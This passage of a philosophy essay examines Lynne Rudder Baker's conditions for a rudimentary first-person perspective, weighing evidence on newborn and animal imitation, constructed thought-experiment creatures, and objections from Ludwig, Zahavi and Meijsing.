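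Thirteen researchers, including Meltzoff and Murray, replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*. Several of them had reported imitation in newborns themselves. They listed eleven flaws in the design that they thought had pushed the results towards zero. They also reanalysed the raw data and found imitation of tongue protrusion at all four ages. This was the only gesture they defended in the reanalysis, whereas the original claim had been about faces and hands generally. Both sides could use the same data because the babies' response to a tongue exceeded their response to seven of the ten other displays, and the disagreement is partly about which comparisons should count. Oostenbroek, Redshaw and colleagues answered the critics in *Re-evaluating the neonatal imitation hypothesis* (2018).

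Davis and colleagues then pooled the whole literature, which comprised 336 effects from 33 separate samples of newborns in 26 papers. On average, babies produced matching gestures more than non-matching ones by 0.68 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96), a fairly large effect. All seven authors had worked on the 2016 study, so they had no obvious motive for finding a positive average.

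But the studies disagreed far more than chance would explain. The team tested thirteen features of method that earlier reviewers had blamed for failures, and none accounted for the disagreement. Some of the standard advice was contradictory, because Meltzoff and Moore had said that babies should not meet the experimenter before the test, while other researchers recommended a session for getting acquainted. The institution of the researcher in charge did predict the size of the effect.

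Davis and colleagues see two possible explanations. Some laboratories may do something important that nobody has written down, or newborn imitation may not exist and the positive average may come from researchers' freedom to choose what they measure and report. Other fields show a similar pattern. One review of psychotherapy found no study in which the founder of a treatment published results against it. The link with institutions doesn't show which laboratories are right, and the laboratories that find nothing have commitments too, but because of that link the average of 0.68 cannot settle the question.

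Later work has not settled whether newborns imitate. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* reports an experiment in which babies no more than three days old saw a tongue protrusion, a head tilting upwards, or one of two finger movements. Each gesture increased only in the babies who had seen it, which arousal alone would not explain. But the experiment compared each gesture with only three alternatives, while the 2016 study by Oostenbroek and colleagues used ten, so it was less able to rule out a match that arose by chance. The youngest babies in the 2016 study, however, were about eleven days old on average, so that study could have missed an ability that newborns have for only a few days.

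Some evidence suggests that the matching fades. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains*, a review, reports that tongue matching disappears around the end of the second month in both humans and chimpanzees. Defenders of newborn imitation think the maturing brain begins to suppress the movement, and that imitation later returns as a deliberate act. The reviewers prefer the view that infants learn to imitate, starting towards the end of the first year, by connecting what they see with what they do. They also mention a proposal that the newborn's tongue movements are part of the development of feeding and breathing and are unrelated to copying. When a journal published that proposal in 2017 with 21 commentaries, Davis and colleagues counted ten that rejected newborn imitation, six that defended it and five that took no side.

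The learning view also has problems. In *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026) gave four-month-olds daily sessions in front of a mirror, where they could see their own faces move as they felt them move. After two weeks, the part of the brain that handles movement and bodily feeling responded more when these babies watched other faces, but they did not copy the faces any more than the control group did. Two weeks may be too short, but if babies learned to imitate simply by linking sights with movements, one might have expected some effect on copying.

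Very young babies may match a few gestures, but the general ability to copy what they see that psychologists credited them with when Baker wrote her criterion now looks doubtful.

Baker, in *Beyond the Cartesian Self*, credits newborn babies with rudimentary first-person perspectives, "like chimpanzees and other higher mammals". If newborns cannot imitate, the three-condition criterion, which requires imitation, contradicts this claim. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may begin at around six to eight months. If so, a four-month-old baby would not be a person on Baker's theory, although she introduced the rudimentary stage so that babies would be persons.

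If newborns imitate only tongue protrusion, and stop at two months, the result is hardly better for Baker's account. A baby would seem to meet the condition at birth, fail it at two months and meet it again some months later, although on Baker's view a person exists exactly as long as her first-person perspective does. Baker could reply that the baby keeps the ability while the brain suppresses it, much as a sleeper keeps the ability to speak. That reply is coherent, but whether the person still exists after two months would then depend on why the imitation stops.

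She could also read "a capacity to imitate" more generously, so that a newborn has it because it will learn to imitate. But on that reading an early foetus has the capacity too, so the third condition would add nothing to sentience and intentionality in distinguishing the baby from the foetus.

### Which animals imitate

Baker's account also required dogs, cats and nonhuman primates to be able to imitate. The most famous evidence came from Vicki, a chimpanzee raised at home around 1950 by the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes. She copied everyday actions such as brushing her teeth, and after training she could imitate on the request "do this", even when the action was fairly new to her. By the 1970s textbooks stated that apes imitate.

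Psychologists have since become less sure. *The Comparative Study of Imitation Mechanisms in Non-Human Primates* (2016) opens by acknowledging that more than a hundred years of research have produced no agreement on whether primates can imitate, partly because experts disagree about what imitation is. The most important distinction is between imitation and emulation. Suppose an ape watches someone drag in a banana with a rake, using an odd twist of the wrist. If the ape emulates, it learns that the rake brings the banana and gets the banana in its own way, whereas if it imitates, it reproduces the twist. Davis and colleagues report that great apes typically emulate, while children copy even the parts of an action that serve no purpose.

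The psychologist James R. Anderson concludes from the primate literature that great apes can learn to imitate gestures when taught, including arbitrary ones, but that monkeys do not appear to be capable of imitation. Some researchers have reported gesture matching in newborn macaques and chimpanzees. Oostenbroek and colleagues think their results cast doubt on these reports too, because the studies used similar methods.

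Claudia Fugazza and Ádám Miklósi have taught dogs to watch their owner perform an action and then repeat it on command. It is less clear how much dogs copy people without such training. Baker later included cows among animals with a rudimentary perspective, but it is far from obvious that cows copy much at all.

If the condition means imitation in the strict sense, monkeys are the strongest counterexample. Baker ascribed the rudimentary stage to nonhuman primates without separating monkeys from apes. A monkey that keeps track of its changing rank, flees from a leopard and reaches for fruit seems to have as good a claim to a standpoint as a chimpanzee. Solitary animals would also have difficulty meeting the condition. An octopus grows up without parents and spends most of its life alone, so it has little chance to copy others. In 2012 a group of scientists declared that octopuses have the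 neural basis for consciousness. If they are right, an octopus might feel, want and hunt and still fail Baker's test because it is bad at learning from other octopuses.

A strict definition of imitation would also require abilities beyond the rudimentary stage. Anderson discusses the idea that true imitation involves understanding what the other creature is trying to do. The main evidence for this idea is that 18-month-old children, after watching an adult try and fail to do something, perform the action the adult intended. If imitation requires this understanding, it requires beliefs about another creature's aims, which is higher-order intentionality. No newborn has shown such beliefs, and neither have most of the animals on Baker's list.

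Baker's phrase "to some degree imitative" suggests a looser definition. Many animals join in when others start to run, feed or call. If this counts as imitation, monkeys, dogs and cows meet the condition, but so do shoals of fish, and the condition no longer separates the animals Baker had in mind from the rest. It is also unclear whether imitation is a single ability. Subiaul argues that what looks like one general human skill is the combined work of many separate mechanisms, each specialised for copying a different kind of thing. An animal might then be good at copying sounds but very poor at copying movements. Songbirds that learn their songs from adults are an obvious example, and the criterion doesn't specify whether copying sounds alone is enough.

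In *Beyond the Cartesian Self*, Baker cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who gave the same tests to two-year-old children and to adult chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did better only on tests of social skill, which covered learning from others, communicating and reading intentions. Baker used this result to show how social human beings are. But it also suggests that imitation is mainly something that separates children from apes, whereas her third condition treated it as something they share.

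### What the infant has and the chimpanzee lacks

Baker relied on the infant's remote capacity for the robust stage, never on imitation, to separate persons from animals. She also calls this a second-order capacity, because it is a capacity to acquire a capacity, and contrasts it with one that someone has "in hand", as a cyclist asleep in bed has the capacity to ride. Her bicycle comparison does not by itself separate infants from apes, since circus chimpanzees ride bicycles and a young chimpanzee therefore has the remote capacity to ride too. On her view, the young chimpanzee lacks the remote capacity to conceive of itself as itself.

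In *Beyond the Cartesian Self*, Baker describes how a human infant realises that capacity. The infant begins by looking where its mother looks. Later it notices that she is attending to something else, and so becomes aware of her as a conscious being. This shared attention prepares it for language. It learns words such as "toy" by using them and being corrected, and eventually has enough concepts to apply some of them to itself. Baker's example of a child who has reached this stage is her two-year-old niece, who found a cousin called Donald taking toys out of her toybox and shouted, "Dammit, Donald, mine!" Baker took "mine" to show that the girl knew that she herself was the owner.

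A chimpanzee infant can feel, want and act from its own position, but it does not go on to develop the concept of "mine". Baker writes that for nonhuman animals the rudimentary stage is "the end of the first-person line". She accepts that human infants differ only in what they develop later, since she says that if nobody ever reached the robust stage, nothing important would set human persons apart from other primates.

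For Baker, a remote capacity for the robust stage is not enough to make something a person, because a person exists only when an organism can actually support the rudimentary stage. A human embryo cannot yet do this, although it might seem to have the remote capacity because it will usually grow into a child who says "mine". A chimpanzee can support the rudimentary stage but has no capacity for the robust one. On this account, only the infant is a person, because it has both capacities.

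Critics can ask what in the infant explains this capacity. Baker held that biology finds no gap between humans and the other higher primates, so it is puzzling that a human newborn should have the capacity and another newborn primate lack it, when neither can yet do anything that shows the difference. Her best reply is that a biologically small difference can have enormous effects, just as a millimetre of metal can determine whether a key opens a door. The difference between the two brains need only be enough to make a language learnable.

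Vicki's case offers some support for this reply. The Hayeses raised her like a human child, in a home with people who talked to her, and she learned to say about four words. Baker holds that nobody can have a language without other speakers, so an infant left alone on an island would also fail to learn one. But Vicki had speakers around her, so the obstacle was in her. Other apes have since learned signs or symbols, and researchers dispute how close these come to language. In the 2008 commentary, Baker allowed that apes, pets or even domestic robots might someday be able to give and ask for reasons, and said that we should then include them as "one of us".

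Human infants with severe brain damage are a harder case. Some will never learn a language or think of themselves as themselves, however much people talk to them. It is difficult to say in what sense such a baby has a remote capacity for the robust stage that a chimpanzee lacks. According to Kaiser, Baker's 2012 paper holds that a person must belong to a *kind* that typically develops a robust first-person perspective. The baby then counts as a person because other members of its kind develop one.

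This answer makes the baby a person, but it is not clear which kind Baker can mean. If she means human organisms, a baby is a person partly because of its species, and she had insisted in 2005 that biology does not decide such matters. If she means persons, the answer is circular, since the question was whether this baby is a person. She could instead judge each infant by its own capacities and accept that a few human infants are not persons. That would be consistent, but many people would find it a good reason to reject the theory. She could still hold that we have duties to these infants, since in 2008 she based duties to higher animals on their sentience.

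Another objection is that Baker treats humans and other animals differently when they acquire a rudimentary perspective. In 2008 she wrote that dogs, cats and nonhuman primates have their perspectives *contingently*, because each animal exists before it acquires one. A human organism also exists before it acquires one. Yet in Baker's view, a new being that has the perspective essentially comes into existence when a human organism acquires it, while nothing new comes into existence when a chimpanzee does. Kaiser calls this difference "an arbitrary and unjustified restriction", a phrase that Donald Griffin, a pioneer of research on animal minds, used for the denial of self-awareness to animals.

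Baker has a general answer in her account of constitution, on which the same sort of change can produce a new thing in some circumstances and not in others. Ink on paper produces a dollar bill only if the right authority is behind the printing. Similarly, she could say, feeling and wanting produce a person only where there is also a capacity for the robust stage. The comparison shows that the asymmetry need not be arbitrary. But the authority behind a dollar bill can be checked at the time of printing. The infant's capacity is also supposed to be there from the start, yet the only evidence for it is what infants later do.

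Reichlin, in *First-Person Morality and the Role of Conscience*, objects that Baker draws the line between the rudimentary and robust stages too neatly, given how social infants are from early on. Her own account of shared attention supports him. A baby that notices its mother looking at something else is doing more than perceiving and acting from its own location, but it has no self-concept yet, so it seems to be somewhere between the two stages. Baker could reply that a line can be real even if children take months to cross it, as they do in learning to walk. This seems right, but it makes those months important, and much of what happens in them is learning from other people, including by imitation.

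Imitation fits Baker's theory as part of how infants reach the robust stage. Making it a condition of the rudimentary stage risked excluding newborns and monkeys. She also did not need it to deny that animals are persons, because the requirement of a remote capacity already excluded them from personhood. In 2013 she stated the criterion without imitation.

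## 2013 and 2014: two conditions, and whether they are enough

Baker stated the two-condition criterion in her 2013 book and restated it in two 2014 papers, using a different verb nearly every time. Some of her wordings make sentience and intentionality only necessary for a rudimentary first-person perspective, while others suggest that the two together are sufficient.

### Necessary, or also enough?

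Baker's book has the strongest wording. Ortúzar Lyon's (2013) review, *Lynne Rudder Baker, Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, reports that in the book the rudimentary perspective *consists in* having sentience and intentionality. If so, the two together are both necessary and sufficient for it. According to the book's abstract, infants and animals "with consciousness and intentionality have rudimentary first-person perspectives". This also suggests sufficiency, but it is weaker evidence, because a sentence of the form "those with X have Y" can be true even when X is not enough for Y.

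Baker's claims in the 2014 papers are more cautious. In *Human Persons as Social Entities*, Baker defines the rudimentary stage as a capacity for intentional behaviour that "requires consciousness and intentionality". In *Cartesianism and the First-Person Perspective*, Baker writes that the stage "entails" them. Both verbs imply that consciousness and intentionality are necessary for the stage, but not that they are sufficient.

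The second paper also uses the word "ingredients". An ingredient is part of what a thing is made of, so this word too implies that both conditions are necessary. It doesn't quite imply that they are enough, because ingredients can all be present without being combined.

Two shorter versions each leave out one of the conditions. In the first of the 2014 papers, Baker ascribes the rudimentary stage to nonhuman mammals that are "capable of intentional behavior", without adding that they must be conscious. Flanagan summarises the book as holding that all conscious beings have a rudimentary perspective, without mentioning intentionality. If every conscious animal also has goals, the omissions are harmless. As definitions, though, the two versions give different results for any creature that meets only one of the conditions.

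Baker probably meant sentience and intentionality to be enough. She names no third condition in either paper, and her account of when persons begin depends on there being none. She says infants are born with "minimal consciousness and intentionality" and takes this to show that they have the rudimentary perspective. If the perspective required anything else, she would have had to show that newborns have that too.

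### What became of imitation

Baker may have dropped the imitation condition by 2013, or she may still have included it in "consciousness", a word she had used in 2012 for the whole rudimentary stage. She kept that usage at least in part. Ortúzar Lyon notes that the two stages in the book correspond roughly to consciousness and self-consciousness, and in 2014 Baker still described growing up as a path "from consciousness to self-consciousness".

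The second possibility, that "consciousness" means the whole rudimentary stage, is hard to reconcile with the 2014 papers. Baker would then be listing the stage as one of its own ingredients. She also used "sentience" as a synonym for "consciousness" in 2014, and sentience doesn't include imitating others.

*Human Persons as Social Entities* argues that persons are social through and through. Baker could easily show this for the robust stage, because language is social, but she found the rudimentary stage much harder. There she appealed to the fact that natural selection works on groups, and admitted that she was not confident that communities had been necessary for the stage to develop. Requiring a capacity to imitate would have given her a far better argument, because a creature needs somebody else to imitate. She didn't use it, which is the best evidence that she no longer thought a rudimentary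 perspective required that capacity.

So imitation was very likely no longer a condition by 2014. The evidence that it was already gone in the book is weaker. Neither 2014 paper contains a retraction or a reason for the omission, so it is unclear whether she changed her mind or just stopped mentioning it.

### Four constructed creatures

The following creatures are constructed cases, and only the last has to exist. They separate the conditions to show what each contributes.

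An imaginary animal, the *basker*, lies on a rock and feels the warmth of the sun, and the cool when a cloud passes. It prefers neither, and it never turns towards the sun or attends to one thing at the expense of another. The basker is sentient in the broad sense, but it directs neither its attention nor its body at anything, so on Baker's criterion it has no first-person perspective. Unlike the basker, a person who cannot move a muscle still wants things and listens to the voices in the room, and so has intentionality. Some readers will think that the criterion excludes the basker unfairly, since there is something it is like to be one. Flanagan's version of the criterion would include it.

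The *forager* has goals but no feelings. It leaves its nest, wanders until it finds a seed, and then goes home in a straight line. If someone moves the nest while it is out, it searches where the nest used to be. The best explanation is that it wants to get home and takes home to be in that spot, so it has intentionality. It also has a location from which it acts, because the nest lies ahead of it and to its left. But there is nothing it is like to be the forager, so it does not meet Baker's criterion.

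If the forager behaves intentionally but feels nothing, then intentional behaviour does not in general require consciousness, which is a problem for one of Baker's definitions. She could deny that its trips are intentional behaviour, but they meet the usual test, since beliefs and desires explain them best. She could also say that she meant only the intentional behaviour of conscious creatures. That is coherent, but it makes consciousness a separate requirement rather than something intentional behaviour implies.

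The *patchwork animal* combines the two cases. It feels warmth and cool exactly as the basker does and hunts for seeds exactly as the forager does, but the warmth never affects where it goes. It feels nothing about seeds, nests or predators, and it searches without any experience. The animal is sentient and has intentionality, so it meets both conditions, yet it is difficult to say what its point of view would be. The states that present it with a world to act in are not the ones it feels. If one neighbour only listens to music and another only reads maps, there is not a third person who does both, and it is not obvious why a shared body should change this.

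When somebody throws a stick for a dog with a thorn in its paw, the dog might set off, slow down, stop to lick the paw, look at the stick again and limp after it. Its pain and its wish for the stick each affect how far it acts on the other. The dog and the patchwork animal both have everything on Baker's list, but they differ in how those items are related.

A defender of the criterion might insist that the patchwork animal has a perspective, only a poor one. This is consistent, but the perspective would then have nothing to do with how the animal gets about, and Baker introduced the rudimentary stage as a capacity for *acting* from somewhere. A defender might also reply that no such animal could have evolved, which is roughly DeGrazia's reason for thinking that sentient animals are agents. That may well be true, but it is only a reason to expect never to meet a patchwork animal. An account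 of what a perspective consists in should still be correct about one. If the patchwork animal lacks a single point of view, sentience and intentionality are not jointly sufficient.

### Whether the "origin" joins them

Baker's fullest description of the rudimentary stage contains more than the two conditions. In *Cartesianism and the First-Person Perspective* she calls it the capacity of a conscious subject to perceive and interact with things from a first-personal "origin". On this description, a single subject both perceives and acts from one origin, which seems to be what the patchwork animal lacks.

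Unfortunately, "origin" has an ordinary spatial meaning, and both the patchwork animal and the forager have an origin in that sense. The patchwork animal's warm skin, eyes and legs are all in the same place. *The differentiation of perspectival phenomena*, part of an essay on how people experience their own bodies, criticizes researchers for overlooking how many distinct things "perspective" covers. This is a good example, because seeing from a place is different from being a single subject of everything that happens there.

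It is unclear whether an animal has one spatial origin. In *Why a perceptual zero-point amounts to nothing*, Gallagher (2025) argues against the idea that the first-person perspective starts at a bodily zero-point. A dog sees from its eyes, smells from its nose and pushes off from its feet, and these are some distance apart in a large dog. If the dog has a single "here", that is because it combines these sources when it acts. The origin would then result from this unity and could not explain it.

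Perhaps the argument depends on the word "first-personal" instead. In that case we need to know what makes an origin first-personal. If an origin is first-personal because one conscious subject perceives and acts from it, then the phrase assumes that there is one subject, which is the point in doubt for the patchwork animal.

Baker's writings on persons make it harder to supply an answer for her. In *Baker's First-Person Perspectives*, Weber discusses an imaginary operation in which surgeons divide someone's brain, keep the halves apart for a while and then reunite them. He reports that in 2000 Baker held that this person would have two streams of consciousness but only one first-person perspective. So on her view, a single perspective can include experiences that are not had together. He also reports that she thought nobody could give informative conditions for when a perspective is the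 same one. If she applied this to animals, she could say that the patchwork animal either has one perspective or doesn't, and that this is simply a fact. Nobody could refute that claim or use it to decide the case.

Weber adds that the operation could last any length of time, from a second to several years. After years apart, the two halves would surely have been two people with two perspectives. But if there is still only one perspective after a second apart, one perspective must become two at some exact duration, which he finds incredible. The objection is less serious for the rudimentary stage, because Baker allows that stage to come in degrees.

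Berger's (2015) review, *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective, by Lynne Rudder Baker*, contains a better way to join the conditions. It describes the rudimentary stage as the ability to perceive the world from a location *in order to* engage in goal-directed behaviour. The wording is Berger's, but it fits most of what Baker wrote, and it relates one condition to the other. If the perceiving has to be conscious, the patchwork animal fails, because its conscious states do nothing for its goals. The criterion would then require that an animal is sentient, that it has intentionality, and that what it feels helps determine which goals it pursues. This adds a third condition, but one that is much easier to justify than imitation, because it only connects the first two and requires no new ability.

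### Ludwig's evidence that the parts come apart

Ludwig (2022), in *The First-Person Perspective Is Not a Defining Feature of Consciousness*, argues that feeling and having a standpoint don't always go together in real minds. If he is right, the patchwork animal is harder to dismiss as a fantasy. He rejects the widespread assumption that every conscious experience represents the world as centred on a subject. He quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who places "I" at a singular point, "the origin of my own space", which is very close to Baker's phrase.

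Ludwig acknowledges that "first-person perspective" can also mean that experiences belong to somebody, or that people have special access to their own experiences. His argument concerns only the idea that a subject and its orientation are part of what an experience represents. He tests this idea as one would test any proposed marker of consciousness, by asking whether such representation occurs in all conscious processes and only in conscious ones.

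He says two kinds of unconscious process have it. One is emotion. When experimenters show people an emotionally charged picture but mask it so that they are unaware of it, their brains and bodies still react emotionally. Ludwig argues that emotions mark things as good or bad *for* someone, so even an unnoticed emotional reaction must represent the subject. That inference is doubtful, because a berry can be bad for an animal without any state of the animal representing the animal, and an unnoticed fear might represent only a threat over there. Baker relied on the same distinction when she credited animals with thoughts like "danger in that direction".

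His other example, visually guided action, is more convincing. When you reach for a glass of water, your visual system keeps track of where the glass is relative to your body and updates this as you move. You are aware of hardly any of this, and Ludwig remarks that working it all out consciously would be a heavy burden even for such a simple movement. The coding is by definition centred on the body, which makes it useful for reaching. So something in a person can represent things relative to a point of origin without any feeling.

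Ludwig begins his case for the opposite claim, that some experiences lack a first-person perspective, with size constancy. A friend walking away from you does not seem to shrink, although the image on your retina does. Ludwig infers that the experience cancels out information about where the viewer is. The example is weak because the friend still looks further off, in a certain direction and with their back to you. You still experience the scene from where you are standing, even if one feature of the experience does not vary with distance.

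Ludwig also appeals to psychiatric disorder. Some people with schizophrenia experience certain thoughts as not their own, a symptom called thought insertion, and some describe a weakened or lost sense of being present in their own experience. Psychedelic drugs, meditation and long solitary confinement may have similar effects. He thinks it plausible that these experiences do not represent a subject as their point of origin. Thought insertion can also be interpreted differently, since someone who complains that a stranger's thought has got into her mind still takes the mind to be hers. And people who describe having lost themselves entirely are remembering an experience they had. Neither reply is decisive, but these cases are much more open to dispute than the reaching arm.

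Ludwig denies that consciousness guarantees a first-person perspective. Baker held the reverse, that a first-person perspective guarantees consciousness, and the psychiatric cases don't affect that claim. They do threaten Flanagan's version, on which all conscious beings have the perspective. They also threaten the claim that sentience and intentionality are together sufficient, since a patient who has lost any sense of being the point of origin still feels and wants things. Baker has a reply, because she describes the first-person perspective as a *dispositional* property, which a thing can have even when it isn't showing it, as sugar is soluble while still in the packet. A person could therefore keep the capacity through an episode in which her experience isn't organised around her.

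The reaching arm is the harder case for Baker's claim that the rudimentary stage entails consciousness. If unfelt processes can represent the world from an origin, then perceiving and acting from a place does not require feeling. Baker can answer that she spoke of a conscious *subject*, and a visual system is not a subject. This seems right, and Ludwig's evidence concerns parts of conscious people, not whole animals that feel nothing. But then sentience is in the criterion because Baker thought a standpoint has to be felt by somebody, not because it follows from the idea of an origin.

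The person reaching for a glass in Ludwig's example partly resembles the patchwork animal, since unfelt processes guide the arm while the person consciously sees the glass. Unlike the animal, the person reaches because they feel thirsty. So the clause joining the two conditions should not require an animal to feel every adjustment it makes, because then nobody would have a perspective. It is enough that some of what the animal feels affects what it pursues or avoids.

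### How the stage could have evolved

Baker thought that the rudimentary perspective arose gradually, and sketched how in what she called a "Just-So story". In it, many species each contributed a little towards sentience and intentionality over many generations. Eventually one species, whose immediate ancestors almost had a rudimentary first-person perspective, behaved in a clearly intentional way and clearly had one. She also thought that the perspective is more fine-grained in more complex animals.

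If both ingredients come in degrees, the criterion is vaguer than "if and only if" suggests, because some animals will neither clearly meet nor clearly fail the conditions. This is no more an objection to the criterion than borderline cases of baldness are to the word "bald". It is more of a problem for Baker's theory of persons. She says that a new entity comes into existence when a human organism can support a rudimentary perspective, and an entity does not seem able to half exist.

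The story does not explain why sentience and intentionality should have developed together. Natural selection may explain it. Selection cannot favour a feeling that makes no difference to what an animal does, because such a feeling does not affect whether the animal survives and breeds. If selection built up sentience gradually, as Baker supposed, then feelings must have affected behaviour all along, and the resulting animals would be like the dog with the thorn, not the patchwork animal. This reasoning fails if feeling arose as a by-product of something else that was useful. But on Baker's own account, we should expect the two conditions to be connected, even though she left the connection out of her definition.

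Baker used the story mainly to argue that the rudimentary stage is social. She reasoned that selection needs competition, competition needs groups, and some of these groups had become communities by the time intentional behaviour appeared. Competition does need more than one individual, but plants compete for light without forming communities, and solitary hunters compete for prey. Baker conceded that one might doubt this part of the argument and still accept that the robust stage is social.

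### Why Baker thought it could not be explained away

In much of her 2013 book, Baker argued against the view that a complete scientific description of the world would leave no place for the first-person perspective. One can get rid of an apparent property either by reducing it, showing that it is really something else, or by eliminating it, showing that a complete account of what exists can do without it. Baker claimed that neither works for the rudimentary stage of the first-person perspective.

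She argued against elimination using the example of the dog that keeps fetching a stick. The argument is good, but it defends only intentionality, one of her two conditions. The forager's trips for seeds would be just as puzzling if we didn't attribute goals to it, yet it feels nothing. So we may need to assume that an animal wants things to explain what it does, without having to assume that it feels anything.

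Baker said much less about animals when she argued against reduction. She counted a property as reducible only if the local microphysical properties entail it, meaning roughly that the facts about the particles in that place guarantee it. She asserted that those facts guarantee neither consciousness nor intentionality, but the argument she worked out in detail is about "I wonder how I'm going to die". In *Can subjectivity be naturalized?*, Baker (2013) likewise argued that nobody can reduce or eliminate what a self-concept expresses without losing something. On her view a dog has no self-concept, so this argument does not apply to dogs.

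Baker's standard for reduction also makes it rather easy for something to count as irreducible. She held that a tractor is irreducible because something is a tractor only if people have certain practices and uses for it. An object of the same shape that formed by chance in outer space would not be a tractor. The dog's perspective could likewise be irreducible without being mysterious.

Flanagan objects that many naturalists already accept that experiences are real and irreducible. He holds that conscious states are brain states with an objective and a subjective side, and he complains that Baker defines naturalism in a way that excludes this view. Levine argues that a naturalist can accommodate what Baker thought naturalism could not explain, particularly by treating the mind as a system that computes with representations. These objections mostly concern the robust stage, but they apply at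 least as well to the dog. Either kind of naturalist can agree that the dog wants the stick and that its paw hurts, and can accept sentience and intentionality as the conditions for having a standpoint, while disagreeing with Baker about what the wanting and the hurting ultimately are.

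## Objections that the two conditions ask too much

Some philosophers think an animal can have a first-person perspective by meeting weaker conditions than Baker's. Most of them hold that feeling is enough, whether or not the animal can also direct its attention or its body at anything. On this view, the basker, the imaginary animal that feels the sun and does nothing about it, has a first-person perspective. Some of these critics were responding to Baker's stricter position of 2000, so their arguments need adjusting before they apply to the two-condition criterion.

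### Every experience is an experience for someone

The best-known argument that feeling is enough comes from phenomenology, a tradition begun by Edmund Husserl at the start of the twentieth century that studies experience as people live through it. In *Subjectivity and Selfhood* (2005), Dan Zahavi defends a claim he finds in nearly all its major figures, that consciousness always involves a tacit awareness of oneself. Phenomenologists call this *pre-reflective self-awareness* because they think people have it before they reflect on anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* entry quotes Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a man counting the cigarettes in a case. The man is attending to the cigarettes and not to himself, but if asked what he is doing, he can say at once that he is counting. Sartre inferred that the man had been aware of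 counting all along.

Zahavi's argument has roughly these steps:

1. There is something it is like for a subject to have an experience, such as tasting ice cream.
2. The subject must therefore have some acquaintance with the experience.
3. Smelling crushed mint differs from watching a sunset, but in both cases the subject is acquainted with the experience as its own.
4. Being acquainted with one's experiences in this way is a minimal form of self-awareness.
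5. So every creature that has experiences is self-aware.

In 2005 Zahavi called the feature that all experiences share "mineness". In *The Time of the Self* (2012) he also calls it *for-me-ness*, and holds that denying it in effect denies the first-person perspective. In a footnote that Kaiser quotes from the 2005 book, he says that any organism with felt experience has a primitive self-consciousness and a "core self", and he leaves it to others to decide whether beetles and worms have such experience.

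Sartre's example supports this less than it seems to. The man's quick answer shows that he could turn his attention to his counting whenever he liked, but he might have been able to do that without already being aware of it. Beetles also can't be tested this way, because they can't answer the question.

The step from having an experience to being acquainted with it needs the most defence. According to the higher-order theory, a rival account, a mental state is conscious only if the creature has a further mental state about it. Peter Carruthers, who holds a version of this theory, concludes that most animals and human infants have no felt experience. Phenomenologists reply that if the further state has to be conscious, it needs another state about it, and so on without end. If it doesn't, they argue, it is hard to see why adding one unfelt state to another should make either of them felt.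 They conclude that acquaintance with an experience is part of the experience itself.

This is a good argument against higher-order theories, but it doesn't establish that such acquaintance exists. A sceptic can say that the animal simply feels pain. Zahavi would answer that a pain nobody is aware of is not a felt pain at all. That is plausible, but "being aware of the pain" then seems to mean no more than feeling it, and the conclusion that sentient animals are self-aware becomes trivially true.

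Zahavi expected the complaint that his definition includes too much, and he replied that for-me-ness marks a real difference. In the encyclopedia entry, he and Shaun Gallagher point out that seeing your sadness is not like living through my own. They argue that if experiences had no for-me-ness, my own mind would be closed to me, or would appear to me just as other people's minds do. Seeing sadness and living through it do differ, but the difference may be only that one of us is sad and the other is looking at a sad face.

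The "core self" is also a less demanding idea than its name suggests. David Hume looked for his self and found only perceptions, such as heat, cold and love. Sartre wrote in the 1930s that someone absorbed in an experience finds no ego in it, and that an ego appears only when the person reflects. Zahavi accepts that there is no self to find in addition to the experiences. He identifies the minimal self with the first-personal way in which a subject has its experiences, so a beetle would have a core self if its experiences were its own.

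This argument does not rely on intentionality, so the basker has a first-person perspective in Zahavi's sense, and Baker's second condition is unnecessary for that kind of perspective. Sartre would not have left intentionality out, because he held, much like Brentano, that consciousness is always consciousness *of* something. But the basker could be conscious of warmth and still lack intentionality in Baker's sense.

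Baker can reply that Zahavi has redescribed her first condition, sentience. She had no reason to deny that a feeling belongs to whoever feels it, but she can deny that this gives the animal a standpoint on the world. Zahavi explains that by a weak first-person perspective he means first-personal access to one's own experiential life. That is a perspective on one's own mind, whereas Baker's rudimentary stage is a perspective on sticks, hedges and looming figures. The basker has the first and lacks the second. I think this reply protects the criterion, but only by showing that "perspective" has two uses and that the criterion defines one of them.

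### Being alive as the lowest degree of perspective

Meijsing asks for even less than Zahavi, since on her gradualist account a creature need not feel anything to have a perspective of the simplest sort. She describes a development in which each stage builds on the one before:

- **Life.** The biologist Francisco Varela argued that a living thing creates a perspective merely by maintaining its own boundary, because the surroundings as they matter to the organism are not the same as the surroundings that a physicist would describe.
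- **Movement.** To move purposefully, an animal needs feedback about the position of its body, and proprioception supplies it.
- **Perception at a distance.** Only animals that move about have senses such as sight and echolocation. A very slow creature can do without them, because it can stop at the first touch without injury.
- **Self-perception.** Meijsing follows the psychologist James Gibson, who held that an animal perceives itself whenever it perceives its environment. A man looking at a landscape also sees his own nose.

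The concept "I" comes much later. In her view, a mouse that doesn't get stuck in its hole has a first-person perspective, and so does a zebra that shades its young with its own shadow.

This fits Baker's criterion rather well from movement onwards, and she could adopt it as a fuller version of her own account of gradual evolution. The examples leave out only feeling. The forager, the imaginary animal that finds its way home without any experience, could also avoid getting stuck in holes.

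Meijsing attributes a first-person perspective even to bacteria and oak trees, on the grounds that there is no sharp cut-off between life and the more sophisticated stages. But a gradual development can start from something of a different kind. Building a house starts with digging a trench, which is not even a rudimentary house, although there may be no exact moment when the site becomes one.

Another of her motives is to be able to say that she was there throughout her operation. If she is essentially a being with a first-person perspective, that perspective has to last through the anaesthetic, and the obvious thing that did last is her life. She thinks the same about coma and dementia, and asks why people dread ending up in such a state if they would no longer exist to be in it. The dread is real, but people feel it beforehand, from the standpoint they have now, so it doesn't show that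 they would have a standpoint then. Baker's appeal to a capacity also already allows a first-person perspective to last through the anaesthetic.

In a note, Meijsing concedes that the organism's point of view is not a first-person perspective in Baker's sense, and calls it a first, primitive step towards one. She had in mind the demanding sense Baker used in 2000, but the concession also holds for the rudimentary stage, which needs a conscious subject. At its lowest level, then, her account does without Baker's two conditions only because it describes something other than a first-person perspective. To show that intentionality is unnecessary, a critic would need an organism that has a rudimentary first-person perspective in Baker's sense but lacks intentionality, and the oak is not one.

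### What a dog knows when another dog is familiar

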